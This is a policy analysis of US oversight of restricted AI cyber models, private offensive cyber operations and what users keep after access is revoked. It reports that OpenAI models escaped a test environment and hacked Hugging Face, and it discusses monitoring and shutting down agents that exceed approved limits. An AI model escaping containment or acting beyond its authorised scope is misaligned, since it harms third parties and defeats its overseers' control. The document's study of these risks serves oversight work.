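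The timing supports the view that OpenAI acted out of fear. Two weeks after its main rival lost two models, OpenAI postponed a launch it wanted, then resumed it once the government agreed. But fear may not have been its only reason, because OpenAI had promised to cooperate before the directive existed and has an established practice of releasing models in stages.

Tillipman describes how government contracts could make the framework compulsory more slowly. An agency buying AI could give a bidder a better rating if its model has gone through the framework, and later make this a condition of bidding. A contractor could then demand the same from the developer whose model it uses, even if that developer sells nothing to the government directly. FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies before Congress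 wrote it into law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June already directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. Tillipman was writing in June, before the framework existed, and was predicting its role in contracting from precedent. Developers had already seen from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that defying the government as a customer could have serious consequences.

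"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June and early July, when the government controlled the release of the newest models from two leading companies. The system since August is harder to judge. The best evidence that it is not licensing would be a developer declining to take part, releasing a covered model anyway and suffering no consequences. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders might not recognise such a case.

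### Discretion and its defenders

The first argument for the government's role is urgency. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had alarmed officials, and Congress had no law ready. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days, according to Mitchell. A review before release gives agencies a chance to find dangerous abilities and prepare defences while few people can use the model.

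The NSA can also test a model using classified information, which the developer lacks, about foreign hackers and weaknesses in government systems. It has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Tillipman, who criticises the order's design, accepts that confidential testing is defensible. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable and describes a government benchmark as a sturdier basis for model review than President Biden's 2023 AI order.

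Participation is formally voluntary, and the largest developers accepted the arrangement and helped shape it. Just Security finds this suspicious because established companies gain when they and the government jointly decide who gets new technology first. They can present themselves as responsible while making it harder for competitors to enter. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of trusted-partner status. By September, membership was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

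Early access is worth money, so being chosen as a partner is a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. No public evidence shows that officials in the current administration chose a partner for political reasons. But the public cannot check, and a federal judge found in August that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected in June to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

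Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework was unfinished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish the unfinished framework with a date and a version number. National security is a stronger reason to withhold the tests and the partners' names than to withhold the eligibility rules or an explanation of how companies can appeal.

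OpenAI and Anthropic both want the government to have a role, but under different rules. OpenAI complied in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It also planned to press for mandatory evaluation of advanced systems, and one of its executives told Politico that no laboratory should make the decision alone. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would also give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

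These positions are closer than they seem from the argument over the word "licensing". Even critics of the June directive would let the state stop a dangerous release if Congress defined the power and a court could review its use. Tillipman proposes that the civilian testing centre publish a common method, accredited outside testers apply it, and the NSA contribute classified threats in a confidential annex. Her proposal is mainly about testing models. For choosing partners, the government could borrow from Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which publishes the evidence it requires for Red Team Access but not a list of the organisations it admits.

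## Private companies authorised to carry out cyber operations for the state

The US government also wants to select companies to break into computers without their owners' permission, which the controlled access programmes forbid. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum setting up a programme in which vetted US companies would hack foreign criminal groups for the government. Earlier in the year, CyberScoop reported, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. In late September, Geller (2026) reported in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that Cairncross was defending the programme as a benefit to all Americans.

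*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that private firms have long supplied the government with tools and access for offensive operations. Microsoft also has a unit that uses legal means to dismantle criminals' infrastructure. Under the memorandum, a company's own staff could carry out intrusions.

### What the memorandum permits

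The White House memorandum covers cyber surveillance and cyber "effects" operations. In a surveillance operation, the company enters a system without the owner's permission and collects information, intending to remain undetected. It may manipulate or briefly disrupt the system, as long as it does not intend physical effects or a loss of use. In an effects operation, the company manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems, the data on them, or physical infrastructure they control.

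The target must be a "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organization". This means any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests, unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. The definition sets no minimum group size or level of damage.

The memorandum excludes only groups wholly operated by a state, though CSIS interprets it as forbidding action against any state-associated group. A ransomware gang that does occasional jobs for an intelligence service but otherwise works for itself is therefore a permissible target. The memorandum also presumes that a foreign group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection, so a group that officials know little about is a permissible target too.

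### One operation from start to finish

Suppose a US security firm wants to shut down a ransomware gang's servers after the gang has attacked American hospitals. The firm must first join the programme run by the National Coordination Center, a federal body created under a 2025 order on immigration enforcement. It signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and its technical skill, staff, premises and reliability are vetted.

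The firm must also show "proven performance of cyber operations". The memorandum is meant to include small firms as well as large ones, but US law has given private companies few ways to build such a record outside government work and penetration testing. The two departments can also choose to require a bond or escrow deposit of at least $1 million, which the firm forfeits if it breaks its contract. The public text doesn't reserve any of that money for people harmed by an operation.

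Once admitted, the firm can make commercial agreements with hospitals and other businesses, which may pass it threat information from their normal work. It must disclose these agreements to the Center. Federal, state and local agencies can also point out threats. The firm then identifies the gang's servers, fills in a standard template and proposes an operation.

Officials next check the proposal against other government activity, a step called deconfliction. The State Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon take part. An intelligence agency, for example, may be watching the same servers and would lose its source if the firm shut them down. If the operation is directed at an American or raises questions under the Constitution, federal law or international law, the Justice Department reviews it, and the firm may need a court's permission. Some of the workflow is in a classified annex to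 the memorandum, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026).

Two executive directors, one from each department, run the programme. They must review every proposal, and a company can't act without their written approval and direction. Each director can approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. It is unclear from the public text whether one director can go ahead over the other's objection.

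Neither director may approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Just Security's August article *AI-Cyber Operations* describes this as a prohibition, but the rule restricts only the two directors and leaves open whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

The firm then acts "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If it discovers that the operation has exceeded the approved limits, it must stop, carry out "minimization procedures" (limits on keeping and sharing data it should not have collected) and immediately notify the Center, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all involve an American target, a computer in the United States or a computer that an American controls. If the gang had been running its attacks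 from a German clinic's hijacked server, the duty to stop would protect the clinic only if the approved limits excluded that server.

The firm must also report immediately if it comes to believe that an approved operation could cause death, serious injury or an armed attack, but here the text does not expressly require the firm to stop. This is a strange omission, which the operating procedures could easily correct.

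Under the memorandum, officials evaluate at least once a year whether the firm should stay in the programme. This is stricter than Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their cyber programmes, which set no date for a new review.

### What has happened since August

The programme's two executive directors had until 11 October 2026 to establish operating procedures, and they can approve only operations that comply with those procedures. In early September the Justice Department was still working through the rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*). Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them. If those leaders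 include the executive directors, the deadline very probably passed without any procedures in place.

By early December neither department appeared to have published any procedures, and no participants or operations were publicly known. In August the White House did not respond when The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked whether any companies had agreed to take part. The memorandum does not require the government to publish the procedures or name the companies, so the programme could be further along than it looks.

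A status report is due to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by 8 February 2027. The memorandum does not require anyone to send it to Congress.

### The legal basis, and the comparison with letters of marque

The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes unauthorised access to computers a crime but exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum uses almost the same words, placing the programme within "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement. Federal control therefore has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because the more closely officials direct a company, the easier it is to argue that the intrusion is the agency's own activity and therefore exempt.

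That argument may still be hard to make when the company found the target, proposed the operation and built the tools. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) writes that the memorandum "purports" to give companies immunity from federal prosecution but does not shield them from civil lawsuits over collateral damage. The firm also warns that if the government later prosecutes gang members, disclosure rules could expose a company's tools and staff in court. An exemption in American law does not bind other countries, where the same intrusion may be a crime.

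CSIS considers the legal authority for these operations unsettled. Offensive cyber operations traditionally rest on military powers (Title 10 of the US Code) or intelligence powers (Title 50). Parts of the Justice and Homeland Security departments have intelligence powers, but neither department has military powers. Some of the planned work also looks more like law enforcement than military or intelligence work.

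Before the memorandum, people debating policy often cited letters of marque, government commissions that let private shipowners attack and capture enemy vessels. The owners and their ships were known as privateers. The idea is much older than the 1800s, the date CSIS gives, and the Constitution of 1787 already gave Congress the power to grant such letters. The table compares US practice in the War of 1812 with the memorandum.

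| | Letters of marque in 1812 | The August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A declaration of war and an act of Congress | A presidential memorandum that relies on existing law enforcement powers |
| Permitted targets | British ships and cargo | Foreign criminal groups that are not part of a state or wholly under its direction |
| Control | The captain chose which ships to attack, and a court reviewed each capture afterwards | Officials approve each operation in writing beforehand and supervise it |
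| Reward | Owners and crew shared the proceeds of a lawful capture | Payment unresolved in October; no right to seized assets in the public text |
| Financial security | A compulsory bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for ships with more than 150 men | An optional bond or escrow of at least $1 million |
| Records | A daily journal, handed to customs officials | Reports to the National Coordination Center |

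Privateering and the authorisation of private cyber companies both use a state commission to turn otherwise criminal conduct into public service. Both also use a bond and written records to discipline people the state cannot watch all the time. But a privateer could attack any enemy ship he met at sea, whereas an authorised company needs new approval for each operation. In this respect, the company is more like an ordinary government contractor than a privateer.

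Payment affects which targets people choose. Prize money drew privateers towards merchant ships with valuable cargo and away from warships. An authorised company could have a similar but weaker incentive, because it can earn money from the businesses that supply it with threat information. It might propose operations against the gangs that harm its clients most, even if other gangs do more harm overall. The duty to disclose these contracts lets officials look for this bias, though they can only choose among the operations that companies propose.

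The law of naval warfare also recognised letters of marque, so privateers who held a valid one could usually expect other states to treat them as lawful combatants and not as pirates. Most European powers gave up privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, which the United States never signed. An employee of an authorised company who is arrested abroad has no comparable legal status to invoke.

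### Capacity and speed

Supporters point to the scale of cybercrime, which by some estimates costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. CSIS argues that government staff are already stretched, while large technology companies own much of the infrastructure criminals use and in some cases have intelligence abilities comparable to a state's. It also expects small specialist firms to benefit, since the current market for offensive tools tends to shut them out.

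Companies that want to disrupt criminals currently obtain narrow court orders case by case. The law firm Steptoe doubts that judges can approve effective operations quickly enough or have the expertise to do so, and thinks a single route for proposing and approving operations could be more efficient.

The argument for capacity is the stronger of the two. More companies can find more targets and prepare more operations, but the number carried out depends on how fast officials can review proposals, because several agencies must check each one for conflicts before two directors review it. Whether the new route is quicker than a court order will depend on the operating procedures.

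CSIS warns that working out whether a group is criminal or state-run can take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The presumption of independence avoids this delay because officials only have to check whether clear intelligence shows that a government is behind the group, not prove that none is. This is faster, but it means accepting that more state-run groups will be mistaken for criminal ones.

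### Mistaken targets, escalation and imitation

Russia is the hardest case. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that it is difficult to draw a line between criminal hackers and the government there. CSIS adds that North Korean state hackers commit crimes to evade sanctions and that some Chinese hackers moonlight for personal profit. Scam compounds in East Asia are thought to have the approval of local elites. In such cases, an American company could damage a system that a foreign government uses or protects, and that government might reasonably treat the damage as an attack by the United States. The day after the signing, Coker (2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*.

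The target might also retaliate against the company. According to CSIS, firms have told policymakers that they fear for their employees' safety, particularly from drug cartels. This matters because the administration counts Mexican cartels among transnational criminal organisations, and some of them use spyware and other malicious software. A company that joined to fight ransomware might not want to act against an armed group that can find out where its staff live.

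CSIS recommends that the government give companies a list of permitted targets, with the intelligence behind it, and begin with a pilot such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. With a list, companies would mostly not have to guess whether a target has ties to a state, although the process would be somewhat slower than under the presumption. The pilot is sensible because the government can return money taken from the wrong person more easily than it can undo the loss of a foreign hospital's data.

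Other governments could also copy the American rule. Suppose Russia did, and a US firm broke into a computer in Moscow. The firm would probably have committed a crime under Russian law, and because it also serves commercial clients, Russia could say that the US government does not wholly direct it. The rule would then let Russian companies attack the firm as a foreign criminal group. The United States would find it awkward to object to the rule itself and would have to argue about the facts.

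Supporters can rightly reply that Russia and China don't need an American precedent for what they do in secret, since Russia already tolerates criminal hackers and China already relies on private suppliers. The precedent would matter more for what the two governments can defend in public, and for countries that have so far kept offensive operations within their own agencies.

### When an authorised company is also an admitted user

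The memorandum does not mention AI models. It directs the Center to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate, but does not address the tools companies use in operations. Just Security notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI-run operations. A security firm could therefore be an authorised company and also have Red Team Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Red from OpenAI.

Under the published rules, a firm with government approval to attack a ransomware gang's servers could not use its ordinary model access to do so. Both providers require the system owner's permission for a simulated attack, which the firm would not have. Government approval may make the intrusion lawful in the United States, but it does not change the firm's contract with the provider.

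A provider would have difficulty enforcing this rule while the firm prepares its operation. The firm could use the model to analyse the gang's malware, which even Anthropic's lowest access level allows, and then to test a copy of the gang's server software on its own machines. Both would look like defensive research to the provider. Only using the results against the real servers would clearly break the rule, and the firm could do that without the model.

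The provider could also agree to different terms, as Anthropic did when it allowed offensive cyber operations on Pentagon platforms. The government might prefer to run the model on its own systems, because the prompts that Anthropic normally stores could reveal an operation's target and plan. If it did, the provider could no longer detect misuse.

A third option is an open-weight model, which needs no provider's permission.

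AI agents would also make the duty to stop less effective, because the duty begins when the company discovers that something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they took a hacking action every 25 seconds on average. At that rate, an agent would take nearly 150 more actions if the company needed an hour to notice a mistake. The directors' written approval describes the operation as planned, but an agent may find a route that nobody planned, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked outside companies to complete a test.

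### Eight proposed safeguards

An article in Just Security proposes eight safeguards for AI operations under the programme. It draws on a May report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about agents that could run cyber operations at the level of sophisticated criminal groups. According to the report, operators could lose control of such an agent if its goals differ from theirs, an adversary exploits it, or several agents fail together. The table compares the proposals with the memorandum's public text.

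| Proposed safeguard | What the memorandum already requires |
|---|---|
| Test each AI system before use in a realistic, secure simulation of a network | Nothing for AI systems; companies must show technical skill and past performance |
| Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and notify Congress of each decision with reasons | Approval of each operation, but no certification of tools or notice to Congress |
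| Monitor the system in real time during testing and use | In part: federal supervision, with no technical standard |
| Build in ways to intervene, constrain the system or shut it down, and train operators to use them | In part: a duty to stop, with no required means of stopping |
| Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter | In part: companies must report their activities |
| Allow AI operations only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | In part: foreign criminal groups only, with no narrower list for AI |
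| Impose stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness | In part: loss of the bond, if the departments require one |
| Report more strictly when an AI operation exceeds its limits, including to Congress and, where possible, the public | In part: immediate notice to the Center and the Justice Department |

The memorandum partly covers six of the eight. It has no real counterpart to the first two because it regulates companies and operations and leaves the tools to the companies.

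Of the six, the means of shutting a system down would add the most, because a duty to stop is of little use if the company can't reach the agent, for instance when it is running on a machine inside the gang's network. Real-time monitoring is harder to achieve. Just Security calls for it to be "robust, effective, and scalable", but also says that the most capable AI systems still lack effective safeguards. If the monitoring does not yet exist, the proposal is in effect a temporary ban on long-running agents, which may be the right policy for now.

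Testing in a simulated network would catch agents that ignore instructions or break out of their assigned area. It would be less useful for predicting harm to bystanders, because criminals often work from rented or hijacked computers and testers cannot know in advance what else is on them. Restricting operations to a narrower set of targets would do more to reduce that risk, and CSIS's pilot on cryptocurrency wallets would be a reasonable place to start.

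Under the memorandum, a company's report that it hit the wrong target goes to the Center and then to the Justice Department, both of which have an interest in the programme's reputation. Just Security proposes that the Center also inform the congressional committees on defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs. CSIS wants Congress to decide which committees have jurisdiction, and worries that if all of them do, some matters will be overseen by none.

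## What remains after access ends

Revocation is the withdrawal of access by the provider or a government. It stops a former user from asking the model anything new, but it doesn't remove what they have already obtained, such as lists of software flaws, working exploits, passwords, or training data for a model of their own. Residual capability is what a former user can still do because of the earlier access.

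### What revocation does

To end access to a hosted model, the provider closes the account and cancels its API keys, so requests using those keys fail. It also ends open sessions, because users might otherwise stay logged in. If the special access consisted only of relaxed safeguards, the provider can restore them and leave the customer with the public version. The contract may end at the same time or later.

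Ending access is more complicated with AI agents, because an agent usually consists of a model on the provider's servers and a program on the customer's machine that carries out the model's instructions. When the provider ends access, the program gets no new instructions from that model. But a nightly scan the agent scheduled will keep running, and an account it created on a server will still exist. Some agent programs also switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. The provider can't stop any of this from its side.

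A customer that wants to comply may first have to find out where it uses the model. After the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Greenberg Traurig pointed out that companies may have built access into internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that relay prompts.

Hosted access can end quickly, as it did in April for the forum group that had used Mythos Preview without permission. On the evening of the June shutdown, the developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script to detect when Fable 5 stopped working for him. Fable 5 stopped at 9.59 p.m. Washington time, just over four and a half hours after the government's letter reached Anthropic.

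Providers' contracts also make it easy to end access. OpenAI's general terms of use let it suspend or end access at any time, for any reason and without having to give notice, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms. Organisations in the company's cyber programme have a separate services agreement, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* adds the programme's conditions to it. Presumably, then, a firm could lose its cyber access and keep its ordinary account.

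### Installed and copied weights

If the customer holds the weights, the installed model keeps working after the provider closes the account. The provider can still sue, or refuse to supply new versions and technical help. This is the case with the Pentagon's Claude Gov models, which Anthropic cannot stop.

A provider could deliver encrypted weights that run only while a licence server keeps renewing permission. But on a classified network with no outside connection, the customer would have to operate that server itself. Military customers also have good reason to refuse a model with an expiry date. The D.C. Circuit judges who ruled against Anthropic in September were worried that a model could shut down in the middle of an operation.

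A provider has little control over a model's weights once it has handed them out. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan. Meta could turn down later applicants and ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't disable the copies people had already downloaded.

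In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but cannot reverse it. The model had no abilities that Mistral considered too dangerous for the public, so the leak did limited harm. A restricted cyber model could leak in the same way if its provider gave the weights to outside organisations.

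This form of residual capability ends only if the holder deletes every copy. A contract can require the holder to sign a statement that it has done so, but the provider can rarely check. A copy that is kept loses value only as newer models overtake it, and even an outdated model can find flaws in software that nobody maintains.

### Unpatched flaws and working exploits

After using a restricted model for six months, a security team may have a long list of flaws, some with exploits that the model wrote to prove they were real. The team keeps all of this when its access ends, because the list is on its own computers and the exploits are ordinary code that runs without the model.

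No former user is publicly known to have attacked anyone with findings from a controlled access programme. The closest precedent is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after losing control of its hacking tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

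In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments attributed the attack to North Korea. In June the Russian military used the same exploit in NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate.

Both attacks came after the patch and succeeded largely because many organisations had not installed it. Closing every account on the NSA's own network would not have stopped them. Ending a former user's access to a model would likewise not disable the exploits they had already built with it.

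The comparison with EternalBlue fails in two respects. The NSA never gave the Shadow Brokers access, whereas an admitted user obtains its findings legitimately. The NSA also kept the flaw secret, which left others to find it by chance, while a provider can give the same model to the software's maintainers, who may well find and repair the same flaws. EternalBlue is therefore good evidence that an exploit outlasts its owner's control, but weaker evidence of how long flaws found with a shared model will remain unrepaired.

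### How quickly the findings lose their value

Suppose a former user holds 1,000 unpatched findings on the day its access ends, and that half of those left are fixed every 90 days. The number that still work after *t* days is

1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/90)

This gives 500 after 90 days, 250 after 180 days and about 60 after a year. The figures are illustrative, and the table shows how much they depend on the speed of repair.

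| Days since access ended | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 90 days | Half fixed every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 125 | 500 | 707 |
| 180 | 16 | 250 | 500 |
| 365 | Fewer than 1 | 60 | 245 |

Patching determines how steeply these curves fall. Revoking access doesn't change them, because the provider has no influence over the user's list or the vulnerable machines.

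Revocation stops the user from adding to the list. At the 90-day rate, a user with continued access would have to find about 7.7 new flaws a day to keep its total at 1,000, which a capable model might manage. Cutting off a hostile user is therefore worthwhile even though the user keeps its existing findings, and doing so a month earlier prevents a month of new ones.

The example is too optimistic if some flaws are much harder to fix than others. Web browsers mostly update themselves, while a hospital scanner may run the same software for a decade. If 100 of the 1,000 findings concern devices that nobody ever updates, about 154 remain after a year and 103 after two years. Without those devices, only about four would remain after two years, though even one may be enough for an attacker.

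A flaw should count as fixed only once administrators have also installed the patch. Publishing a patch can increase the risk for anyone who delays installing it, because attackers can study the patch to identify the flaw.

Halving every 90 days also assumes that somebody has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in 2017 and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical stockpile, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. At that rate, about 943 of the 1,000 would still work after a year. AI models have since made searching for flaws much faster, so fewer would probably still work today, but a flaw is still likely to last longer if its finder doesn't report it.

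A provider could therefore reduce the capability users keep after access ends by requiring them to report each flaw within a fixed time of finding it. After revoking access for misuse, the provider could also search the account's stored answers for unreported flaws and warn the maintainers. Under Anthropic's standard retention rule, it could search only answers from the last 30 days and any its systems had flagged.

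### Leftover credentials and agents

The provider can cancel the keys to its own service, but not the passwords and access tokens that a user collected for other systems while using the model. For example, a penetration tester may have a temporary account on a client's network, and the tester's agent may have created several more. Only the client can close these accounts, and it has to know they exist to do so.

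People sometimes keep access to an organisation's systems after they leave. In September 2018, about five months after resigning from Cisco, an engineer got into the company's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines, according to the US Justice Department. This shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts on Cisco's Webex Teams service for up to two weeks and cost the company about $2.4 million in staff time and refunds. The engineer went to prison. The case didn't involve AI, but an AI agent could make a failure to revoke access more likely, because it can create credentials faster than people keep track of them.

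The simplest remedy is an expiry date. Anthropic requires programme members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a forgotten key soon stops working. A client could likewise give testers accounts that expire when the test is due to finish. It could also have the agent record every account and scheduled task it creates.

### Models trained on the restricted model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it can produce similar answers without the teacher.

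AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If OpenAI had then closed their account, they would still have had the examples and the improved model.

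A student model trained by distillation does not acquire all of the teacher model's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced computing power. Distillation works better for preserving selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system, so these limits offer little reassurance if one of those skills is finding software flaws.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, the agencies allege that Moonshot alone used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers, some of which removed the information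 that could identify the sender.

When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems switched to another automatically, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Revoking one account therefore interrupted their access only briefly. To shut out such a user, a provider has to recognise that many apparently unrelated accounts belong to the same customer, which may require information from other companies.

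MeriTalk reported that the agencies recommended that providers share such information and improve their detection. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. This could be dangerous in a cyber programme, where a hospital's security team might act on a deliberately flawed answer and leave its systems vulnerable.

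China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). A US official told Reuters that in talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments.

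The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and the ministry's general remarks don't address the advisory's accusation that the Chinese companies disguised their requests to get around such terms. The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Sources disagree about how much the companies gained. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

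These accusations mostly concern models that anyone could buy. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity work to an older model, so distillers using public accounts should have learned little about its restricted abilities. Approved users get the answers that public users don't, so their accounts are a better source for anyone who wants to copy those abilities, although vetting and limits on user numbers make it harder to collect millions of answers unnoticed. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, which a busy security team could accumulate in its ordinary work. It is uncertain whether so few would be enough to transfer the ability to find flaws.

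No provider can recall a model that others have distilled from its own. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last because detection would improve. Better detection may well slow developers who need a steady supply of answers from American models to train their next model, but it doesn't weaken a model they have already trained. DeepSeek, for instance, has published the weights of its R1 model, so even DeepSeek can't withdraw it.

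### Licences and phase-out periods

A decision to end access may not take effect for months. In February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. A phase-out protects work that depends on the model from a sudden stop. It also leaves the user with full access while the user knows that access will soon end, which is a strong reason to collect as many results as possible.

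A licence can also delay revocation. On 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, issued a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would have given agencies an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

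The "irrevocable" licence would have lasted only as long as the contract, but a provider could not have withdrawn it before then, for example after discovering that an agency was using the model for surveillance. The same draft prohibited the AI system from refusing requests because of the provider's own policies.

GSA dropped both provisions after industry criticism. Its second draft, published on 17 June, limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to features that the provider already sells commercially (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations, with a formal rulemaking to follow (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). FedScoop's list of the final changes does not include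 a return of the irrevocable licence (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so that licence appears to have been a proposal that lasted about three months and never came into force.

The final clause gives the government more freedom to leave. An agency can suspend its use of a language model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem. If an agency ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The June draft required the agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before terminating for this reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). OpenAI's general terms do not promise users written notice or a chance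 to correct the problem.

Under the June draft, the government also owned the model's answers, including the analyses it produced, and the contractor had to securely delete its own copies when the contract ended. An agency that lost access would therefore keep everything the model had written for it, while the provider would lose its record of those answers. Deleting the copies protects confidential government work but also removes evidence that an investigator might want later.

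A licence gives an agency the right to use a model, but its practical ability to do so depends on who runs the model. A provider that hosts the model can switch it off in breach of the licence, and the agency then has to go to court. If the agency has the weights, it can keep using the model after the licence expires unless the provider sues.

Governments also change their minds. By 27 October, eight months after Trump's ban and seven months after a court suspended it, GSA was offering agencies a 40% discount on Claude, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

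### What people have learned

People who work with a restricted model learn which tasks it does well, how to divide a large job between agents, and how to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. They can apply most of this knowledge to the next model they use. Providers cannot revoke it, and few people would want them to, because defenders also get better at their work this way.

Project Raven is the best-known case of state hacking skills being used elsewhere. In 2019 the Reuters journalists Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman revealed that more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives had worked for a United Arab Emirates hacking unit that spied on other governments and militants, but also on human rights activists and journalists. The operation began under CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor that had US government approval. In 2016 it moved to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and several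 of the Americans moved with it.

In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay $1.685 million to settle criminal charges. The Justice Department said they had provided hacking services without the required export licence, despite repeated warnings. The next year, Congress barred people in certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving.

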